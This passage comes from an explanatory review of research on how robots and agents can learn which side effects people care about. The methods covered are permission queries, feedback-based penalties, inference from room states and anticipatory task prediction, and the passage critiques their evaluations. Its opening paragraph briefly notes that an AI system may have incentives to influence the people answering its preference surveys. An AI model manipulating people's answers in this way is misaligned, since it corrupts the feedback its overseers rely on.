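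A more practical compromise would be for people to run the surveys themselves and apply new weights only to jobs that start afterwards. An agent that optimizes only for its current job would then gain nothing from changing later answers. Carroll and colleagues warn, though, that short-sighted systems can still have incentives to influence people, and that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted.

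## Methods that ask people which side effects matter

Researchers have built and tested several methods in which an agent asks people about side effects. These methods produce a list of changes the agent may make or a penalty for particular actions, rather than an estimate of F. People's answers reveal only part of what a designer would need to know about F.

### Asking permission for specific changes

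*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked features, such as the condition of a priceless vase. For the remaining, unknown features, the robot doesn't know whether changes are allowed, so it treats them as locked until the user gives permission. It then follows the best plan that leaves every locked and unknown feature as it was at the start.

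In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. Other routes go through a closed inner door, and the robot can shorten them by moving either of two boxes. The robot doesn't ask about a third box or another door, because the best plan never involves changing them, whatever the user allows.

To find the features worth asking about, the algorithm first assumes that every unknown feature is free to change and finds the best plan. That plan dirties the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The algorithm then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds the inner door and the first box, and it repeats this until no new features appear. The four relevant features have 16 possible subsets, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them because plans it has already found cover those cases.

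Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. To choose them, the robot considers how much it could regret asking about a set of features q:

MR(q) = max over π′ of [ V(π′) − V(q, π′) ]

Here π′ is any plan that needs at most k permissions, and V(π′) is its value. V(q, π′) is the value of the best plan the robot can still follow if it asks about q and the user allows only the changes that π′ makes. The robot asks about the set q with the smallest MR, called the minimax-regret query.

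Suppose the plans have these made-up values.

| Plan | Permissions needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Move the first box | First box, inner door | 8 |
| Move the second box | Second box, inner door | 7 |
| Walk around the boxes | Inner door | 5 |
| Take a long detour | None | 2 |

If k is 2, the robot's options are as follows.

| Features it asks about | Worst case | Regret |
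|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | The user would have let it move the first box | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Carpet and either box | The user would have let it move the first box and open the door | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Inner door and either box | The user would have let it cross the carpet | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Both boxes | The user would have let it cross the carpet | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the inner door. If the user allows only the door, the robot goes around the boxes. In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best heuristic they knew of.

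Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose users allow a dirty carpet 5% of the time but allow the door and the first box 90% of the time each. Asking about the carpet and the door gives an average value of 4.97, while asking about the door and the first box gives 7.13. Minimax regret makes more sense when the robot has no information about what the user will allow.

Two years later the same researchers dropped the assumption that the robot already has a safe plan, such as the long detour. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts with a probability that each feature is free. It tries to ask as few questions as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

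In one small example, the robot has two routes to a switch. Both change a shared feature, say a door, and each also changes one of its own, say a rug or a box. The user will allow the door with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. A robot that asks first about the feature most likely to be free starts with the rug or the box, and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it needs only

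1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

because a refusal rules out both routes at once. If the user allows the door, the robot asks about the rug, and it needs a third question only if the user refuses that.

The general algorithm looks for features like the door, whose status settles the most possibilities. Zhang and colleagues report that it finds nearly optimal questions with much less computation than a method guaranteed to find the best ones.

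### What a yes or no reveals about the weights

In terms of F, a free feature is like one whose tasks all have zero weight, and a locked feature is like one with infinite weight. The answers therefore divide features into two groups but don't rank them within either group. If the heirloom vase and the cheap drinking glass are both locked and the robot can't finish without breaking one, it has no safe plan and stops, although most people would rather it broke the glass.

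A designer could learn more by including the benefit of the change in the question. Suppose the robot asks, "May I dirty the carpet if it saves you eight minutes?" If the user agrees, the options that a clean carpet preserves are worth less to them than eight minutes. If they refuse, the options are worth more. The robot could narrow a range of 0 to 16 minutes to a one-minute interval in four questions by adjusting the number of minutes each time. This extension is untested and assumes that people can answer such questions consistently.

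Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves alone any feature the user never mentions, whereas a hand-written F doesn't protect a task the designer forgot. In the office with the defibrillator, the robot would keep the cabinet clear even if nobody had thought about the cabinet.

Asking the user only works here if the robot's description includes access to the defibrillator as a feature. If the description includes only the positions of the boxes, the robot will ask whether it may stack them against the wall, and the user may well agree without thinking of the defibrillator. Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that the robot has a suitable list of features and that the user understands it.

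Locking a feature also brings back the problems of a starting-state baseline. If "the door is closed" is locked, the robot can't open the door even if it closes it again, because the feature must hold in every state the plan passes through. If "the sushi is uneaten" were locked in the conveyor-belt restaurant, any plan that let the customer eat would break the rule, so the robot's only safe plan would be to stop the customer from eating. The filtered future-task reward avoids this interference in deterministic environments.

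The same approach might suit language-model agents that handle files and calendars, with each file or appointment as a feature. An agent could ignore the thousands of files that no useful plan would change and ask about the few that remain. But the 2018 method assumes that permission to change one feature is no evidence about permission to change any other. A user who lets an agent delete one temporary file would expect that permission to cover similar files, and would soon tire of being asked about each one.

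### Learning a penalty and limiting the loss on the task

Another approach is to learn how bad each side effect is and then choose a plan that minimises the harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a version by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and minimises it while staying close to the best policy for its task.

One way to do this is to replace the penalty strength β with a limit on how much task reward the agent may give up. This can work when no value of β does. For example, no β made the robot with the glass panel spare the vase when all 200 states had equal weight. Careful work earned a reward of 1, careless work 1.1 and doing nothing 0.

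If the most reward the robot may give up is instead at least 0.1 but less than 1.1, it can work carefully but can't do nothing. Careful work has a loss of 0.99 and careless work 0.995, so the robot works carefully. The difference of 0.005 is enough because the robot no longer compares the penalty with the reward.

The disadvantage is that the limit doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. If the robot may give up only 0.05, it breaks the vase no matter how high the penalty is. It also never refuses a task, even when the side effects are too severe, because doing nothing would exceed the limit.

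### How the form of feedback affects the penalty

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, which Yashwanthi Anand and Sandhya Saisubramanian first posted in December 2024, also learns a penalty. A longer version from February 2026 adds a study with a physical robot. The method learns to label each action in each state as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, extends the labels to states that nobody has judged. The robot adds the penalty to its task reward with a fixed weight instead of limiting how much worse it can do at the task.

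People can provide the labels in several ways, and each can mislead the robot differently.

| Feedback | What the person does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | The robot treats every rejected action as severe |
| Annotated approval | Also grades how bad a rejected action is | The robot learns only about the actions it happened to show |
| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | The robot treats every other action in that state as unacceptable |
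| Annotated correction | Also grades the robot's mistake | The robot can still reject safe actions that nobody graded |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The robot treats the other as severe, even if both are safe |
| Demonstration | Shows the robot a safe action | The robot treats its own action as severe if it differs, even if it is just as safe |

The first version also used gaze. The robot labelled an action acceptable if its outcome matched where the person was looking. This seems risky, because people also look at things they are worried about.

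In simulated tests of each feedback format alone, corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they require a person to supervise the robot constantly. Demonstrations needed less guidance but worked less well. Approval needed many more answers, and letting people grade severity made little difference. Ranking was also less effective alone, but both ranking and approval worked much better when combined with corrections.

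The order of the feedback formats also mattered. In a box-pushing task, demonstrations followed by corrections gave a lower penalty on a smaller budget, but in a task with vases, starting with corrections worked better. A designer would have trouble knowing the right order in advance, which is the main argument for letting the robot choose as it learns. A 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, cited in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, found that users are generally willing to give feedback in more than one format.

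### Choosing where to ask and in what format

The adaptive method repeats four steps:

1. It groups states with similar features, such as states with a vase on a hard floor.
2. It selects states to ask about, taking more from groups where the last answers contradicted its predictions and at least one from every group.
3. It chooses a format and asks about all the selected states.
4. It retrains the classifier on the answers.

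It stops when it has used up its budget or when its predictions are close enough to the feedback.

To measure how far the predictions were from the answers, the method uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = Σ p(l) · ln( p(l) / q(l) )

Here l is one of the three labels, p(l) is the share of actions in a state that have this label according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share the robot predicted. Suppose the robot predicted that all four actions in a state were safe, and a person then rejected one of them. The predicted shares are 1, 0 and 0, and the new shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The formula as written makes D infinite because the robot gave severe side effects a probability of zero. If we replace each zero in the prediction with 0.01, D is about 0.60, so the robot will ask about more states of this kind.

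Using shares loses information about which actions are severe. If the robot predicts that turning left is severe and turning right is safe, but the reverse is true, the shares match and D is zero. The robot then has no reason to pay extra attention to that state, even though it is wrong about both actions.

The method chooses the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / ( V_f · C(f) ) + √( ln t / (n_f + ε) )

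where ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the number of rounds so far and n_f is how often the robot has received this format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely tried. In the fifth round, it is about 1.27 for a format the robot has received once and 0.63 for one it has received four times.

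V_f is the average divergence between the feedback and the robot's predictions after retraining. The researchers call it information gain and intend the robot to maximise it, but the formula divides by V_f, so it favours formats with a low V_f. This may be a misprint, in which case the corrected formula would favour formats with a high V_f. The formula could also make sense as written, because a low divergence after retraining means the classifier has absorbed the feedback.

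### Tests in simulation

Both versions tested the method in three simulated domains. In Navigation, the robot damages grass by driving over it, and the damage counts as severe if the grass is wet. In Vase, breaking a vase is mild on a carpet and severe on a hard floor. In Push, moving a box through a hazard zone causes harm unless the robot wraps the box first. The 2024 version added the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars.

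In these domains, the method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always choosing the feedback format that used the least budget, always choosing the one people were most likely to answer, and choosing states at random. But the robot took longer to finish its task. The table gives the average cost of reaching the goal in the 2026 version, with a feedback budget of 400.

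| Robot | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Earlier method for choosing formats | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive querying | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Full knowledge of side effects | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In Navigation, the method raised the cost by 79% compared with no feedback, which makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that it doesn't substantially affect task performance. A robot that knew all the side effects had only a 42% increase, so the learned penalty probably made the robot avoid some harmless routes.

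The cost also varied between versions. In the 2024 version, the cost of adaptive querying was 49.2 in Navigation and 63.0 in Vase, so the robot seemed too cautious in Vase instead. In Freeway, the method reduced the cost from 61,661 to 1,727, but caution helps with the task there, because a car that hits the chicken pushes it back.

These domains are also simpler than they look. In Vase, the classifier's only inputs are whether a state has a vase and whether it has a carpet, and just three combinations occur. A user could explain the whole rule in one sentence. Zhang and colleagues' approach of asking about features directly would take much less effort here, although it would need a third answer besides "free" and "locked" to distinguish mild harm from severe harm. The simulated people always chose from the safe actions, so these tests can't measure how human mistakes affect the method.

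### A study with people and a robot arm

The 2026 version tested the method with 30 people, aged 18 to 72. Each taught a robot arm to carry a plush toy to one bin and a rigid box to another without hitting obstacles on a table. Hitting a fragile object, such as a glass vase, was a mild side effect if the arm was carrying the toy and a severe one if it was carrying the box. Hitting a sturdy object with the box was also mild.

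Participants first practised giving feedback in four formats: approval, correction, ranking and demonstration. They rated how much effort each took and how likely they would be to respond, and the robot used these ratings to choose formats. Everyone then taught the robot under four conditions, in varying order. The table gives the average penalty from the final run, with its standard error, and the average workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

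| Method | Penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive querying | 3.83 ± 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Earlier method for choosing formats | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 2.64 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 ± 0.37 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive formats, random states | 11.55 ± 1.57 | 2.26 |

Choosing states carefully and using more than one format both seem to help a lot. The evidence that adaptive querying improves on the earlier method is much weaker. The earlier method's standard error was zero, so it received a penalty of exactly 5 with every participant, the same as the penalty for one mild collision. Adaptive querying did better by 1.17, slightly less than its own standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers take the result to confirm that their method causes fewer side effects than all three alternatives, but they report no significance test for the penalties.

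The evidence on workload is similar. Participants found approval less demanding than demonstrations (2.11 against 2.62), the only significant difference between formats. Among the four methods, only random states and the earlier method differed significantly. Adaptive querying had a fairly low workload, but the study doesn't establish that it was lower than any alternative's.

Participants also rated the robot's choice of questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Adaptive querying scored 3.14 for asking about the states they considered important and 3.79 for using the formats they preferred. Both scores are below the midpoint of 4, although the researchers describe the questions as relevant and well aligned with people's preferences. The states where a classifier has most to learn may not be the ones people worry about. If so, a robot that used the same criterion to choose comparisons for estimating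 F might also ask about things that matter little to people.

### Turning severity labels into task weights

Severity labels contain more information about F than permissions do, because they distinguish mild harm from severe harm. However, the designers chose the penalties of 5 and 10. People who label one effect mild and another severe have ranked them, but they haven't said that the second is twice as bad.

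A designer could use the labels to set limits on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that people call a loss mild if it is between 2.5 and 7.5 and severe if it is above 7.5. Suppose also that the toy has a 10% chance of breaking a glass bowl and the rigid box has an 80% chance. If w is the combined weight of the tasks that need the bowl, multiplied by β, the two labels imply that

- 0.1w is between 2.5 and 7.5, so w is between 25 and 75, and
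- 0.8w is above 7.5, so w is above 9.4.

Both labels are consistent with a weight between 25 and 75. People value the bowl equally in both cases, and the labels differ only because the box is more likely to break it. The adaptive method has to learn about the toy and the box separately. If the robot knew how much weight people give the bowl and had a good model of the physics, it could also predict the harm from carrying a hammer without asking anyone.

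F can also cover delayed harm that the labels miss. The adaptive method defines side effects as immediate, so opening the front door would count as harmless even if the wind later knocked over a vase. It also attaches each label to a single action, so it can't represent that a lawn survives one crossing but not fifty.

The adaptive method also initially treats every action as safe, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot initially treats every unknown change as forbidden. If nobody labels a collision with the glass bowl or anything similar, the arm has no reason to avoid one. A prior on the weights in F would give it a reason.

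## Inferring future tasks without asking

Answering a robot's questions takes time. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) cites user studies in which people preferred a robot that watched them and learned their habits to one that needed constant instruction. A designer could try to estimate the task distribution F without asking anyone, using how people have arranged their rooms, what they have asked for before, or what a language model predicts they will want next.

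### What an intact vase reveals

If a vase has stood in a busy hallway for a year, people have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this inference into an algorithm. The robot sees only the room as its previous user, Alice, left it, and reasons as follows.

1. Assume that Alice acted for T steps, starting from some earlier state.
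2. Consider a reward function r(s) = θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features of a state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives each feature a weight.
3. Work out how Alice would have behaved with that reward. The model assumes that she acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences of T steps that end in the observed state, s₀. The sum, p(s₀ | θ), is the likelihood of the weights θ.
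5. Adjust θ to make this likelihood as high as possible, after allowing for a prior on the weights.

The robot then maximises the reward for its task plus β times the reward it has inferred.

Suppose Alice has crossed the hallway 30 times, and that going around the vase lowers her reward by 2 each time, while breaking it would lower her reward by w. If she follows the same choice formula as people comparing clips, she takes the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − 2))). The chance that the vase survives all 30 crossings is then about one in a billion if w is 2, 23% if w is 5, 99% if w is 10, and almost 100% if w is 100. The intact vase is strong evidence that Alice minds breaking it more than taking the detour, but it barely helps distinguish a w of 10 from a w of 100.

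Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small gridworlds where the task reward left something out. They compared it with relative reachability and with a penalty for any change to the features of the starting state.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's direct route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
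| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward includes the train | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

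In the second test, the agent penalised for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The battery tests show why evidence about what people want is useful. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, but the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because it was still running and one of the two batteries was already gone. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because her behaviour would have looked nearly the same whether or not she did.

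The algorithm failed in the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. When Shah and colleagues gave the robot a uniform distribution over Alice's starting positions instead of the true one, some of the routes it considered would have led Alice through the vase, so it avoided the vase.

The robot also has to guess T. If its guess is too small, Alice's few actions could have served many goals, so the robot learns little. If its guess is too large, the robot still learns what to leave alone but underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if Alice collected two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it would infer that she hardly cares about apples.

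These tests gave the algorithm an exact model of each gridworld and features that already included the number of broken vases, so it only had to learn how much each feature mattered. It also outputs a reward for features of the present state, not weights on future tasks. A designer could use the achievabilities V*ᵢ as the features, which would make the fitted θ a set of task weights, but this extension is untested.

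### Simulating the past in larger environments

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples likely pasts instead. It trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict which state came before that action. The algorithm uses these networks to step backwards from the observed state. It then simulates a person acting forwards from the earlier state it reached, based on the current estimate of the reward. If this person breaks a vase that stayed intact in the backward simulation, the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases. It repeats the process to bring the two simulations into agreement.

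The main tests used simulated bodies in a physics engine, and the observed states came from agents trained on a known reward. Given ten snapshots of a running figure called the cheetah, the method scored 6,917 at running, compared with 13,236 for the agent in the snapshots. For running backwards, the scores were 7,917 and 13,361. A much simpler rule, which rewards the agent for resembling the average snapshot, scored 6,245 at running and 12,829 at running backwards. Compared with this rule, simulating the past helped only a little with running and lowered the score for running backwards.

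The full method was better at subtler skills. It learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, while the simple rule produced nothing similar. It also succeeded in every 2019 gridworld where the exact algorithm had, using hand-written features, while the simple rule failed in several of them.

Lindner and colleagues found the backward-looking networks hard to train and limited the simulated past to ten steps in the balancing tests because errors build up. They suggest using the method to avoid side effects, but their large-scale tests measured only running, hopping and balancing, so the evidence on side effects still comes from gridworlds.

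### When the room holds no evidence

We can infer little about the owner of a newly furnished flat from an intact vase, because nobody has had time to break anything or put anything in order. Likewise, we can infer little from Alice's behaviour when T is one or two.

An older room can be misleading if its owner has neglected it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess as Bob's choice would underestimate how much he wants a tidy room. Their model also assumes that one person arranged everything. In a shared kitchen, each person puts up with the others' habits, so its state may match nobody's preferences.

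The algorithm also learns nothing about damage that people could not have done themselves. Suppose a robot is strong enough to topple a bookcase that its owner couldn't move. The bookcase would be standing whether or not the owner cared about it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm would not infer this because human effort didn't put it there.

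In all these cases, the prior largely determines the weights. A designer could make up for some of the missing evidence by combining the state of the room with people's answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as something a person chose from all the states the room could have been in. It treats comparisons and corrections as choices too, so a designer could fit a single set of weights to all three.

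### Planning for the next request

Records of past requests are more direct evidence of future tasks, since something people have often asked for will probably come up again. Researchers in robotics have developed a formula that could use such records. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives one task at a time. The robot chooses the final state s that minimises

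C(s₀, s) + Σᵢ P(i) · Cᵢ(s)

where C(s₀, s) is the cost of finishing the current task in state s, P(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Cᵢ(s) is the cost of doing it from there.

Suppose the robot has to clear a dirty plate from the table. Moving it to the desk takes 5 units of effort and taking it to the sink takes 8. Washing the plate later would take 10 units from the desk but only 2 from the sink, and all other tasks take the same effort either way. The sink has the lower expected total if the probability that washing comes next is above 3/8, so the robot would use the sink if washing made up 40% of requests and the desk if it made up 30%.

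The sum has the same form as the unfiltered future-task reward, with P in place of F and costs in place of achievabilities. A task that has become impossible has no finite cost, so the designer would have to choose a number for it, and that number would determine how strongly the robot avoids permanent damage. Dhakal and colleagues didn't need to choose one, because their robot only moved blocks between coloured regions and could always move them again.

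Planning every possible future task takes too long while the robot is working, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network on about 50,000 example states to estimate the sum. They also let the robot prepare by rearranging its surroundings before receiving any task. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) applied the approach to simulated homes and restaurants. The savings below are relative to a robot that plans each task in isolation.

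| Simulated setting | Possible tasks | Saving without preparation | Saving with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20–25 | 5% | 11% |
| Homes | 50–200 | 5.4% | 40.6% |
| Restaurants | 50–100 | 31.5% | 42.5% |

Talukder and colleagues attribute the small saving in unprepared homes to the tasks, which only involved putting objects in places and so rarely interfered with each other. The figures for preparation are harder to interpret because the formula doesn't count the effort of rearranging. The formula also has no baseline, so the robot may reorganise a whole home to suit the tasks it expects. About 80% of tasks took less effort after preparation, but we can't tell from the average saving whether any of the others were important.

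*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extends the sum to every robot that shares the space. For example, if only the cleaning robot can wash bowls, it should wash a bowl before putting it down, because the cooking robot may need it. Compared with planning each task in isolation, this reduced total cost by 10.4% in a home with two robots and by 20.5% in a restaurant with three. Compared with robots that anticipated only their own tasks, the reductions were 4.5% and 6.7%. Measurements of how much a group gains when a robot considers others' future tasks are rare, although the others here are also robots.

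None of the three studies estimated P from anyone's requests. Dhakal and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and made them equally likely. The 2024 study took its home tasks from ALFRED, a dataset of household instructions, and leaves learning the task distribution to future work. The 2026 study still assumes each robot has a list of its possible tasks and their probabilities. The savings therefore show what a robot can gain from the right distribution, but not how much of that gain would remain if the distribution were estimated with errors.

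### Learning from people's routines

Other researchers have learned from what people do for themselves. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced a dataset that tracks objects in five simulated households over more than 50 days, and used it to predict where objects would move next. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) improved on earlier predictions by also using people's actions. The F1 score, which is high only if a method makes few false predictions and misses few real events, rose from 0.43 to 0.57. Letting the robot ask about people's plans raised it only to 0.60.

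A method that scores well on recorded data may not do well on a working robot, because the robot's actions change what people do. Patel and Chernova tested earlier methods using a language model to simulate a user who adapted to the robot. The methods did much worse, and some created more work than they saved.

The same problem would affect a task distribution estimated from requests. If a robot breaks the vase in its first week, nobody will ask it to arrange flowers. A running count of requests would then give the flower task less weight, so the robot's own damage would make vases seem less important. A designer could avoid this by using only records from before the robot arrived, but those would miss any new habits.

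### Asking a language model what comes next

A language model is trained on text about many households, so it might predict tasks from very few records. Arora, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipate & Act*, gave models a list of household tasks, the routines from two days, and the first two tasks of a third day. The models then had to predict the rest of the third day's tasks. The table shows the share of tasks they missed over 500 trials, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

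| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 36.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.7% | 0.06% |

A simple statistical model, which predicted each task from the one before it using counts from 100 routines, missed 41.3%.

These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. The greater limitation is that Arora and colleagues checked the predictions against routines they had generated themselves, by mixing tasks from activities such as cooking and gardening while keeping each activity's tasks in order. GPT-4's near-perfect score therefore shows that it could continue a pattern from its prompt, but not that it could predict what a real family would ask for.

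More promisingly, the models could adjust their predictions in response to news, which would not be possible by just counting past requests. When a prompt mentioned an urgent meeting on Monday morning, GPT-4 added tasks such as setting up a laptop. Its success ratio over 20 trials of this kind was 0.8.

Arora and colleagues gave the predicted tasks to a planner, which produced a joint plan for them and the current task. With six predicted tasks, this cut execution time by 31%. But a robot that starts tasks before anyone requests them can cause side effects if it guesses wrong. In one trial, the user cancelled breakfast and the robot put the vegetables back. It could not have done the same with fruit it had already cut. Using the prediction only as a weight in F would be safer, because the robot would keep breakfast possible without starting to make it.

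*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of how a person might fail, for example by dropping a glass. Llama 3.3 predicts the next four tasks from the user's last three sequences, and a planner prepares for the current task and the next one. In simulation, the system completed 85% of tasks, compared with 57% for a planner without the model of human failures and 20% for the language model alone. Dash and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right, so it's unclear how much task prediction contributed to this result.

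Other recent work tries to fit predictions to one person. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) learns a user's routine by observation and consults a language model only when its prediction is uncertain. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) stores a user's habits and feedback over a five-day scenario, because scenes that look alike can call for different help in different people's homes. Either method could make the probabilities in F more accurate for a particular household.

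### Rare tasks that matter

Even perfect predictions of what people will do next can make poor task weights, as with the office defibrillator. The formula for anticipatory planning includes a task's probability and cost, but not how much the task matters.

Suppose a robot has to put down a box. Leaving it in front of the kitchen fire extinguisher saves 30 seconds compared with taking it to the storeroom, but would delay anyone who needs the extinguisher by 20 seconds. If one task in 10,000 is putting out a fire, the box adds an average of 0.002 seconds to the next task. The robot therefore blocks the extinguisher unless a second of delay in a fire counts as much as 15,000 ordinary seconds. More records of past tasks would make the estimate of one in 10,000 more precise, but they wouldn't show how much a delay in a fire should count.

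The formula also covers only the next task, although the box may stay there much longer. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the expected delay is 2 seconds, so a second in a fire would need to count only 15 times as much as an ordinary second.

Language models asked for the next few tasks have the same bias, because the question is about what is likely. Dash and colleagues' robot does keep a mop near fragile objects in case someone drops one, but only because they wrote a reward for it by hand. A designer could instead ask a language model what might go wrong in a kitchen and how bad it would be if each piece of equipment were out of reach. Its answer would probably include the extinguisher, but it couldn't account for a particular bucket holding a dead man's bathwater. The household studies described here didn't test this kind of question.

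The state of the room is somewhat better evidence for rare tasks than a request log, which contains no trace of the effort people put into preparing for them. Somebody bought the extinguisher, hung it on the wall and has kept the floor in front of it clear, even though nobody has ever used it. But we could infer only that the extinguisher is worth more than that effort, just as the intact vase was consistent with a weight of either 10 or 100. If the builder installed the extinguisher before Alice moved in, the clear floor is the only evidence of her preferences.

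Designers could still use frequency data alongside human judgements to separate a task's likelihood from its importance, which comparisons alone can't do. When the owner announces a dinner for twelve, the designer could use records of how rarely such dinners happen to decide how far to raise its weight. This doesn't work for a task that has never come up. After 1,000 requests with no fire, the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.3%, so the designer would still have to ask people how much the extinguisher matters.
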